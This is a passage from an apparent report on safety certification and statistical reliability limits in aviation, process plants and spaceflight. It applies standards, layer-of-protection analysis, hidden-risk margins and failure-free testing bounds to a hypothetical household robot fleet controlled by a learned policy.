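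A software level in DO-178C describes how hard the developers looked for mistakes. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the standard as stating that a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", so level A does not mean that software fails less than once in a billion hours. DO-178C also gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data, because its drafters had no confidence in the results of the available methods.

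Daniels and Tudor agree with this, for much the same reason that proponents of STPA refuse to put probabilities on design flaws. One of their examples is a program with a counter that goes up to 65,535 and then returns to zero, so the program works 65,535 times in a row and gives the wrong output the next time. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Anyone who inferred a tiny failure rate from either record would be badly wrong.

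Others reply that software failures do have a rate, because the circumstances that trigger them arise unpredictably. This is sound in principle. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) defends the use of statistics, but it sets conditions for estimating the rate that few developers could meet. The developer must have detected every failure, and future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones. In practice, both sides would reject most of the failure rates that developers claim for their software.

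Without a failure rate, authorities disagree about how much to trust development assurance. Experts from the Brazilian, European, American and Canadian regulators, who met from 2022 to 2025, wrote the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*. They describe a development error as a mistake in the approved design that takes effect only under specific conditions, which the developers probably did not anticipate. This description also fits an unmodelled failure well. Some regulators have asked whether careful development is enough, or whether the aircraft must also tolerate errors, for instance through monitoring or a second system of a different design.

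According to Daniels and Tudor, the European regulator does not accept careful development as the only protection against a total loss of flight controls. It has promoted dissimilar software, in which separate teams write programs for the same task. The evidence that this improves reliability is mixed. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, independently written programs were each very reliable, but more than one failed on the same test far more often than expected. Hatton later calculated from the same data that a majority vote among three programs would still be five to nine times as reliable as one program. Dissimilar software does not protect against wrong requirements, because all the teams work from the same ones. Similarly, two robot policies trained on the same demonstrations would probably have the same gaps.

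### Correcting designs after approval

US rules require manufacturers to report certain failures and defects to the regulator, and airlines to report problems in service. If the regulator finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair, modify or restrict them all.

The process depends on understanding the failure correctly. Regulators issued an emergency directive within ten days of the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, but it did not prevent the second. Changing the design rules takes much longer. In 1999, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, recommended that future airliners have reliably redundant rudder actuation and be able to land after a control jams in any position. The FAA addressed both recommendations in its 2024 regulation.

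A robot company could carry out the equivalent of a directive overnight by sending new software to all 10,000 robots. Finding out about problems would be harder. Airline mechanics record a sticking valve, but a family whose robot spills tea has little reason to report it. If household robots resemble Koopman's car B, for which nearly every surprise is new, fixing known problems would prevent few further injuries.

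### Removing hazards from process plants

In the process industries, inherently safer design means removing a hazard instead of guarding against it. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, promoted the idea from the 1970s onwards. Engineers can keep less of a dangerous substance on site, replace it with a safer one, use it at a lower temperature or pressure, or simplify the plant so that operators have fewer chances to make mistakes. Aviation can use this principle less because aircraft need fuel, speed and height.

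The pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, stored tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical that it needed only as an intermediate. In 1984 the chemical escaped and killed thousands. A factory that consumed the chemical as fast as it produced it could not have released nearly as much, even after a failure nobody had foreseen.

For a household robot, inherently safer design could mean a light arm, weak motors and a lidded cup. Such an arm cannot hit anyone hard, even if the policy commands it to, but it also lacks the strength to help someone out of a chair.

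### Integrity levels and layers of protection

For the hazards that remain, the process industries add safeguards. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics or software, and IEC 61511 is its counterpart for process plants. A safety function might be "close the feed valve if the temperature exceeds 150 degrees". Some functions act only rarely, and others work continuously. A function's safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how reliable it has to be. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the numbers for the four levels.

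| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Ladkin and Littlewood explain that software takes on the SIL of the function it performs, and with it a required reliability, but that IEC 61508 recommends development methods rather than requiring anyone to demonstrate that the software reaches that reliability. In practice, DO-178C takes a similar approach. IEC 61511 also has a design rule that resembles aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures. A SIL 3 function normally has to keep working after one hardware fault, even if calculations suggest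 that a single set of hardware would be reliable enough.

Companies often decide which level a function needs by using layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which examines one accident scenario at a time. A safeguard counts as a layer only if it could stop the accident by itself and shares nothing important with the other layers or with the cause of the upset. If a faulty control computer caused the upset, an alarm on the same computer does not count.

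Suppose a reactor's cooling fails once in ten years. An alarm should prompt an operator to act, but one time in ten the alarm fails or the operator does not respond properly. If the temperature keeps rising, an automatic trip shuts off the feed, and this fails one time in a hundred. The accident frequency is then

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or one accident in 10,000 years. If the company accepts no more than one in 100,000 years, it needs a trip that fails at most one time in 1,000, or a further layer that fails at most one time in ten.

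The one-in-ten figure for the alarm is a rule of thumb. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. It asks manufacturers to show that the crew would notice the warning and could be expected to respond correctly in time.

LOPA covers only the scenarios that a team has listed, but the protection layers can also stop others. The high-temperature trip responds regardless of what caused the temperature to rise, so it may stop a runaway reaction that nobody predicted. This is possible because many different faults in a chemical plant affect the same few measurable quantities, such as temperature, pressure and level. Even there, a relief valve that is big enough for every foreseen release may be too small for an unforeseen one.

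A household robot has some quantities of this kind. Measuring the force and speed of its arm would reveal many ways of crushing or striking someone, but not a lit burner or a bowl of grapes within reach of a toddler. Any trip that relied on these measurements would therefore miss part of λᵤ, the unlisted risk.

### When safeguards fail together

The figure of 10,000 years is valid only if the alarm and the trip fail independently. They might not, for example if both use the same temperature sensor. Engineers often describe this dependence with the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its partner.

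Suppose β is 10% for the trip. The trip fails in 0.01 of all upsets, so a shared cause disables both the trip and the alarm in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of them. The trip also fails independently in 0.009 of upsets and the alarm in 0.099, and these failures coincide in about 0.0009. In total, both layers fail in about 0.0019 of upsets, compared with 0.001 before. With one upset every ten years, an accident occurs about every 5,300 years.

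| Share of trip failures that also disable the alarm | Years between accidents |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 |
| 1% | about 9,200 |
| 10% | about 5,300 |
| 50% | about 1,800 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

In the last row the alarm contributes nothing, because whenever the trip fails, so does the alarm.

Shared causes of failure matter even more when a company adds identical backups to improve reliability. Suppose it installs a second trip of the same type. If all failures are independent, both trips fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the cases where the alarm has also failed, and accidents occur once in a million years, 100 times less often than with one trip. If 10% of each trip's failures also affect the other, accidents occur about once in 93,000 years, or about nine times less often than with one trip. At 1%, they occur about once in 500,000 years, or about 50 times less often.

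Companies seldom have enough data to measure β for their own plant. They usually estimate it from questions about separation, differences in design, maintenance and training, and typically get a value between 1% and 10%. The estimated accident rate with two identical trips therefore depends mainly on judgement. The way a company is run can also cause several safeguards to fail together. At Bhopal, where the owners had been cutting costs, the storage tank's refrigeration was switched off and the flare that should have burned escaping gas was out of service.

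### Five assumptions and a learned policy

Certification in both industries assumes that engineers can write a complete specification, the design stays stable after approval, protection layers are independent, the system has a known safe state, and future demands resemble past ones. None of these assumptions is entirely true of an aircraft or a chemical plant, but they are close enough to true for certification to be useful.

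IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its *specified* safety functions under the *stated* conditions. A learned policy has no full specification, so this probability is not well defined. The FAA suggests a possible way around this by pointing out that a system can be complex inside and still fail in simple ways. For example, a system that predicts wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, can only give a false alert, give misleading information or stop predicting. An assessor could reasonably treat a learned policy the same way, ignoring how it works inside, if the policy only issued warnings. This is harder to justify for a household robot's policy, which moves an arm, because the consequences of a wrong movement depend on everything within reach.

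Stability is easier to achieve, because a company can stop changing the policy. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis. For a new valve, engineers can usually say which parts of the analysis still hold. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in any task, including those the new training data did not cover, so the company would have to repeat all its tests. If it freezes the policy to avoid this, known faults remain in 10,000 homes. Monthly updates, which many customers would expect, would leave almost no time to gather evidence about any one version.

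Independence can fail in ways that even the designers do not know about. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that there was none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A robot's safeguards are likely to share its battery, computer and cameras. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous command once every 10,000 robot-hours, or 2,000 times a year across the fleet, and each one would cause a serious injury if nothing stopped it. A spoken warning that fails one time in ten and an automatic stop that fails one time in a hundred would leave 2 injuries a year if they failed independently. If both depend on one camera, and every failure of the stop is a failure of that camera, 20 injuries a year would remain, which is the fleet's entire allowance.

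A chemical plant can usually reach a safe state by shutting off the feed and cooling down. An aircraft in flight has no such state, so aviation requires enough redundancy to continue flying and land. Household robots need both approaches, depending on the task. Stopping is safe for a robot dusting a shelf but dangerous for one holding a pan of boiling water over someone's lap or supporting a man halfway out of his chair, and cutting the power might be worse. The robot would need to recognise which situation it is in, and if it relies on the learned policy for this, the safeguard is no longer independent of that policy.

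The last assumption is that figures such as "once in ten years" and "one time in a hundred" will still apply. They come from experience with similar equipment and hold only if the equipment continues to meet similar conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software with a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it no longer performs its normal function. If the operating records never contain that combination but a new application sometimes produces it, even a very long record without failures is misleading. Homes will produce many combinations that the records lack, and distribution shift will keep adding to them. The policy also creates some of the demands on its own safeguards. Updating a trip has little effect on how often the cooling pump fails, but a retrained policy may make different mistakes from its predecessor, even in a home where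 nothing has changed.

When a new technology lacks adequate data, the FAA advises manufacturers to build extra caution into the analysis or the design. They can relax this caution as they collect data from service, for example by lengthening the time between checks. A robot company could start with slow arms, lidded cups and a ban on lifting people, and remove each restriction only once it had evidence about the tasks that removing it would allow.

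## How risk predictions compared with the accidents that followed

In several industries, analysts calculated a risk in advance, and later accidents showed how far off they were. A company that cannot estimate λᵤ, the injury rate from hazards missing from its list, could in principle use the typical error in those industries to help decide how much extra caution its new technology needs.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded study by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, is the main attempt to measure this error. An unknown risk is missing from the analysis, while an underappreciated risk is listed with too low a probability. "Hidden risk" here means both kinds. It is broader than λᵤ because it includes listed scenarios whose probability was set too low.

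### Rerunning the Shuttle's risk model

NASA lost two Space Shuttles and their crews. In 1986, hot gas leaked past the rubber O-ring seals in one of Challenger's booster rockets and ruptured the fuel tank. In 2003, Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch.

By the end of the programme, NASA had a detailed model of how a Shuttle could be lost, which included the lessons of both accidents. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied this model to the Shuttle's earlier designs and estimated that the first flight had about a one in 12 chance of killing its crew.

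Benjamin and colleagues then estimated what a careful analyst would have calculated without knowing about the accidents. For two scenarios, debris strikes during ascent and the failure of a solid rocket motor, they replaced the model's probabilities with the much lower present-day values. The true risk was about 5 times the edited model's estimate before the 25th flight, which was Challenger's last, and about 3 times its estimate before the 87th.

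If the true risk before the 25th flight was about one in 10, a careful analyst's estimate of one in 50 would have been too low by a factor of 5. The flight record could not have shown which figure was right, because NASA had a 27% chance of losing no more than one Shuttle in 25 flights at a risk of one in 10, and a 40% chance of losing at least one at a risk of one in 50. The factor of 5 therefore depends on what engineers later learned about seals and foam, and it leaves out any danger they never discovered.

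Real analysts made these predictions:

| Date | Method | Predicted chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | More use of failure data | 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | Model of part of the system | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar model, less integrated | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full model, after Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

The 1982 estimate was at least 100 times too low for the early flights, while the 1983 estimate was only about 3.5 times too low. A newspaper report reproduced in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a Shuttle manager as later saying there had been "no way to know at the time". This seems too generous. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident mentions a count of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed,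 or about one in 25. An analyst who started from that count would have come closer than most of those who added up scenarios, but no such count exists for household robots.

NASA already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the Shuttle, so a longer list of hazards would not have prevented the Challenger or Columbia accident. Benjamin and colleagues blame the accidents on overconfidence after earlier successes and on poor validation, such as using a model of foam damage that nobody had checked across the full range of flight conditions.

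### Rockets and reactors

Unmanned rockets provide many more failures to count. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Of the first five launches of each system, 28% failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the Russian Soyuz and Molniya rockets made over 40% of all the launches and so weigh heavily in the 7% figure. The average failure rate is about 12% if each system with at least five launches counts equally, although two of those systems flew only 5 and 12 times.

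These figures compare early failures with later ones rather than with predictions, because most of the programmes had no formal risk analysis. Benjamin and colleagues used the failure histories to estimate how much of the early risk had been hidden. Soyuz and Molniya, which Soviet engineers developed in extreme haste, had the largest hidden share. The American Delta rocket had almost no hidden risk, because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in 5 of its 10 first-year launches.

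The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt in a nuclear reactor at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for a total of about 15,000 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, so the rate in that period was 10 times the prediction.

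With only three accidents, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 12. If the prediction had been right, the probability of three or more accidents in that time would have been about 4%, so the prediction was probably too low. But it was for American reactors, and only the Three Mile Island accident happened at one. Benjamin and colleagues consider Fukushima the only one of the three accidents to come from a known risk. Operators at Three Mile Island lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem, and those at Chernobyl took actions that no analysis at the time covered.

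| System | Total early risk compared with known risk |
|---|---|
| Delta rocket | about equal |
| Atlas rocket | 3 times |
| US Army equipment | 3 times |
| Shuttle before its 25th flight | 5 times |
| Hydro-mechanical devices | 6 times |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 times |
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | 10 times |

The figures for Army equipment and hydro-mechanical devices are rougher. As the equipment and devices matured, their failure rates fell by factors of up to 6 and 12 respectively, and Benjamin and colleagues assumed that better technology accounted for a factor of 2 in each case.

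In the Shuttle and three rocket programmes, they found that the total risk halved about every 40 flights while hidden risks made up most of it. They attribute the similar pace across the programmes to a shared policy of removing each hidden cause as soon as it was found. But the smooth curve fits the Shuttle poorly. It implies that the risk fell by about a third before the 25th flight, whereas Hamlin found no appreciable improvement over that period. The Shuttle's risk fell in steps, mostly after engineers learned from accidents what to fix. The redesign after Challenger reduced it by about 40%, and the changes after Columbia by about 35%.

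The risk also rose between the accidents. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a government directive, much more debris began to hit the Shuttle. This raised the total risk by about 80%, though nobody had expected the change to affect safety.

### The margin

Engineers routinely keep a reserve for cost and weight but seldom for calculated risk. Benjamin and colleagues propose such a reserve. If K is the ratio of total risk to known risk, a new system meets its safety limit only if

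known risk × K ≤ limit.

They express the margin as K − 1, which is the hidden risk as a multiple of the known risk. Simplified, their guidelines are:

| K − 1 | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and signs that the risk has levelled off |
| about 1 | Little time pressure, safety first, no significantly new technology |
| about 2 | New technology, with either moderate time pressure and cost as important as safety, or strong time pressure and safety first |
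| about 4 | New technology, strong time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety |
| up to 9 | Technology well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, safety clearly second |

Complexity raises the margin because a failure in one part can spread to another in ways the designers did not foresee, especially where one component serves several functions. Dividing work among suppliers without enough oversight also raises the margin. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation worked in metric units and another in imperial. Time pressure matters because hurried people make more mistakes. One standard method of estimating human error multiplies its probability by five when people continually have too little time.

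The ranking of these factors seems plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. It comes mainly from four space programmes that differed in several ways, so nobody can separate the effect of haste from that of new technology.

A company hurrying a new kind of robot to market would probably belong in the row for a margin of 4. With that margin, the household fleet's modelled risk of 0.4 serious injuries per million robot-hours would give a total risk of 2, or 40 injuries a year, twice the target. To meet the target, the company would have to reduce the modelled risk to 0.2.

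Multiplying the known risk makes sense only if measures against known risks also reduce hidden ones. Benjamin and colleagues argue that they often do. After the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs also revealed damage from meteoroids and debris. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow fix doesn't reduce hidden risks. A lidded cup prevents most of the robot's listed burns but does nothing about grapes within a toddler's reach, yet the formula would lower the estimates of both risks.

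The formula can also reward poor analysis. Suppose a careful team models the known risk as 0.4, half of it from pinching, and a careless team overlooks pinching. With K = 3, the fleet fails with the careful team's total of 1.2 but passes with the careless team's total of 0.6. To guard against this, Benjamin and colleagues require that the known risk be consistent with full analyses of similar systems that have long operating records. A company making the first household robots with arms could not carry out this check.

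NASA has recently been reluctant to publish such figures. Wattles reports in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that before the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, NASA put the chance of losing the capsule at one in 125. In March 2026, before four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II, officials declined to give a number because the rocket had flown only once. In *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, Wall (2026) quotes the head of the mission management team as doubting what such numbers mean. He noted that meteoroids and orbital debris are the biggest danger in NASA's models, but the last two disasters began during launch. His doubts are reasonable, but deciding to launch still implies that someone found the risk acceptable.

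### A wrong assumption about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that an error in assessing one listed hazard can exceed any of these margins. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after false readings from one such sensor on each aircraft triggered MCAS repeatedly.

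Boeing's analysts had listed unwanted activation of MCAS as a hazard and rated it "major", two classes below "catastrophic", because they assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested this assumption. Its engineers moved the aircraft's stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. They did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this movement, so the pilots did not experience the other effects of such a reading.

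The crews in both accidents faced those effects at the same time. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. On the first accident flight, MCAS or the same automatic trim system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. According to Business Jet Traveler, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the problem, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidelines.

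The day before the first crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the aircraft was making them automatically, then switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions on any of the three flights.

The rating let Boeing meet a probability limit 10,000 times as high as the limit for a catastrophic failure. It also exempted the sensor from the ban on catastrophic single failures. Multiplying the calculated risk by 5 or 10 would not have made up for these differences.

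Boeing had also extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, late in development, then repeated the simulator assessment and kept the same rating. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames "faulty technical assumptions" by Boeing's engineers, concealment by managers, and weak oversight by the FAA. The NTSB found that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clearly explaining how to account for several simultaneous alerts.

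A robot company could easily make a similar mistake by assuming that a user will press the stop button when the arm does something wrong, and confirming this in a laboratory with volunteers who are waiting for a failure. The woman in the armchair may be holding a cup, distracted by a barking dog and unaware of where the button is.

### Downer's explanation of airline safety

If predictions are so unreliable, it is puzzling that airliners are so safe. The sociologist John Downer offers an explanation in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He first notes that no test programme could demonstrate a rate as low as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, since a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log that many hours. Engineers must therefore rely on models and on tests that only partly resemble real flights. Some of the assumptions behind these will be wrong, even if everyone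 does their job well.

One of Downer's examples is an Aloha Airlines 737 that lost a large section of its roof in flight in 1988. Many small cracks had joined up, which the engineers had not expected when they predicted how the fuselage would tear. Downer calls such events rational accidents because the mistaken beliefs behind them were reasonable at the time.

Downer argues that airliners became reliable because manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them for an enormous number of hours, and investigators trace the causes of accidents so that engineers can remove them. A manufacturer's prediction that a new model will be safe is credible mainly because the model closely resembles its predecessors. He concludes that similar predictions for technologies without such a history, including nuclear reactors, deserve much less trust.

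The rocket data fit this argument. Delta, which descended from Thor, had almost no hidden risk, and the NASA guidelines drop the margin only after long experience with the same or an equivalent system.

A critic of Downer could point to the Boeing 787, whose fuselage and wings are made largely of composite materials. It entered service in 2011 and had no fatal accident for more than 13 years. Its batteries overheated, and regulators grounded it for several months in 2013, but redundancy and other protections may have kept a new fault from killing anyone. In Downer's defence, manufacturers had used composites in smaller parts for decades before building whole fuselages from them.

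Another reply is that service experience and formal analysis are hard to separate. Accidents taught regulators to demand protection against common causes and latent failures, and engineers now apply those lessons to aircraft that have never flown. Tests also remove faults that would otherwise have caused accidents. Downer argues convincingly that tests and calculations cannot prove a rate of one in a billion, but this does not show how much they help to achieve it. The 737 MAX partly supports his argument and partly complicates it. Its designers changed an aircraft with decades of service, and the accidents came from one of the changes, so a long family history helps little unless someone can tell which changes matter.

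### Applying the multiplier to a learned policy

With K between 3 and 10, the fleet's modelled 0.4 serious injuries per million robot-hours becomes 1.2 to 4, or 24 to 80 injuries a year. All of these figures exceed the target, which is a good reason for the company to reconsider its launch. Using the multiplier to approve a robot would be riskier. If the company reduced the modelled part to 0.1, the fleet would just pass with K = 10, but only if the 0.1 were sound. Expert judgement about an unfamiliar machine could be wrong by a factor of 100, as the 1982 Shuttle estimate was.

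Hidden risk also has to fall in the way it does for rockets. A rocket failure is obvious, investigators examine the wreckage, and engineers fix the cause before the next launch. This works well if a few causes account for most failures, as with Koopman's car A, but not if the robot is more like car B. A rocket also does much the same thing on every flight, whereas a robot's hour of dusting in one home is poor evidence of how safely it will carry tea in another.

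Retraining is harder to fit into the scheme because the NASA guidelines remove the margin after 125 uses of "the same or equivalent systems", and it is unclear whether a retrained policy is equivalent to its predecessor. The Freon change shows that engineers can misjudge the effects of altering even one material, and retraining can affect every task the robot does.

The cautious approach is to restart the count with every new version of the policy. That may be too strict, since most retrained versions will share most of their training data with the previous one and will usually be better at the tasks the company has tested. Statisticians can calculate how much the old version's record should count toward the new one, but only by assuming how likely a change is to make the policy less safe. Failure records for the arm and an independent force limiter still apply if neither has changed and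 the new policy does not use them in very different ways.

With monthly updates, each version would run for about 1.7 million robot-hours. At the target rate, the company would expect 1.7 serious injuries in that time. If an update raised the risk by 80%, as the Freon change did for the Shuttle, it would expect 3. But without any increase, chance would still produce three or more injuries in nearly one month out of four. The company would therefore probably release the next version before it had noticed the problem.

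## What failure-free operation can prove

Suppose the company freezes its policy, lets the robots work and counts serious injuries. The best possible result is zero, and how much that would prove depends on how long the robots have worked.

### The 3/T rule

If injuries occur independently and at a constant rate λ, the probability that T robot-hours pass without one is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

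e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

At any higher rate, fewer than one in 20 runs of this length would be injury-free. The same rule, applied to separate trials, gave the 3% limit on SafeGate's misses after 100 commands.

To show that it meets its target of one serious injury per million robot-hours, the company needs 3 million injury-free hours. With 100 test robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, this would take 15 years. The full fleet of 10,000 would need only about eight weeks, but the robots would already be in people's homes before the company had shown that they met the target. If the true rate were five per million hours, about 15 people would suffer serious injuries in those eight weeks. Running the test robots day and night would shorten the 15 years to about three and a half, but people rarely use the robots at night, so the extra hours would not represent normal use.

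The test is also hard to pass. A robot that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million hours without an injury. Its true injury rate has to be about a quarter of the target for an even chance of passing, and about one twenty-eighth for a 90% chance. A longer test can allow some injuries and still support the same bound.

| Serious injuries during the test | Robot-hours needed | 100 test robots | Full fleet |
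|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 15 years | 8 weeks |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 24 years | 12 weeks |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 31 years | 16 weeks |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 39 years | 20 weeks |

The company has to choose a row before it starts the test. If it plans for 3 million hours and extends the test to 4.7 million after an injury, a robot exactly at the target has a nearly 8% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

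### Driverless cars and aircraft

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Motor vehicle crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, with about 96 deaths expected along the way.

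Less severe outcomes are much easier to bound. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show a rate as low as theirs. The household robot company could likewise bound the rate of minor knocks and scalds long before that of serious injuries.

Some developers add a safety factor. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) doubles the required distance, which gives 844 million failure-free miles for a limit of 7.1 failures per billion miles. This has the same effect as raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.75%. The extra miles make it less likely that a system passes by luck, but they help little if the test roads don't represent the roads where it will operate.

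Testing cannot feasibly show that a system meets aviation's reliability targets, as Downer also argues. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system whose allowed probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, or an average of one failure every 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

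Butler and Finelli call failure rates below one per 10 million hours "ultrareliability" and rates between that and one per 1,000 hours "moderate reliability". The fleet's target is in the moderate range, so 10,000 robots can demonstrate it in weeks. The same fleet would need 150 years to demonstrate that it meets a limit of one injury per billion hours.

Testing cannot easily show that two safeguards are independent, either. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that the true rate of joint failures could be a thousand times higher, once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal one. A robot company that tests its policy and its automatic stop separately, then multiplies the two failure rates, is assuming an independence that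 its tests have not shown.

### Repairing faults and projecting the trend

Testers normally repair the faults they find, so the software should improve during the test. Reliability growth models are meant to account for this improvement. Analysts record how often the program fails after each repair, fit a curve and extend it to estimate the failure rate of the latest version.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years. Across six programs, the time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

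Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why progress slows down. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove them early and are left with the rare ones. After 40 failures of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times as long as the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 71 times as long. In a study of some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such software resembles Koopman's car B.

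A curve also averages over good and bad repairs. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can increase the failure rate without limit, so a developer can gain confidence in the latest version only by running that version for a long time. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, raise the same objection to projections based on how often safety drivers take over from driverless cars. If the latest update made the car much worse, the projection would not change until the next failure. Takeovers may also become less frequent because drivers who trust the software pay less attention and miss moments when they should intervene. The robot company could be misled in the same way if it treated fewer presses of the stop button as a sign of safety.

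About 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so it had become more important to ask whether the test equipment and failure criteria were right. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for an earlier one.

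Littlewood and Strigini also objected to two uses of their work. Some people cited it for a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but they had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Others argued that regulators are right to certify software without demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion, since nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini think society should instead decide openly whether to accept a weaker requirement or limited confidence in a strict one. That seems more honest for household robots too, since a company that cannot show before launch that its robots cause at most one injury per million hours may still be able to show at most one per 50,000 hours, which would take its 100 test robots about nine months.

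### Starting from prior belief

The 3/T rule ignores everything the company knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate seems beforehand, and revises it in light of the results. For an observer who starts with no idea of the rate, Littlewood and Strigini derive

P(no failure in the next t hours, given none in the first T) = T/(T + t).

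After any failure-free run, the next run of the same length therefore has a 50% chance of also being failure-free. After three million injury-free hours, the fleet would have a 50% chance of at least one serious injury in the following eight weeks and an 87% chance in the following year.

Better prior knowledge could justify more optimism, but a standard Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, which few assessors can justify. Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors who choose a mathematically convenient distribution add assumptions they have no evidence for. When the data contain few or no failures, these assumptions can largely determine the result.

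Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), requires only a partial belief. The assessor states an engineering goal ε and a confidence θ that the true failure rate is no higher than ε. For the household robot, the company might be 90% confident that the rate is at most one serious injury per 100 million hours, a hundredth of its target rate.

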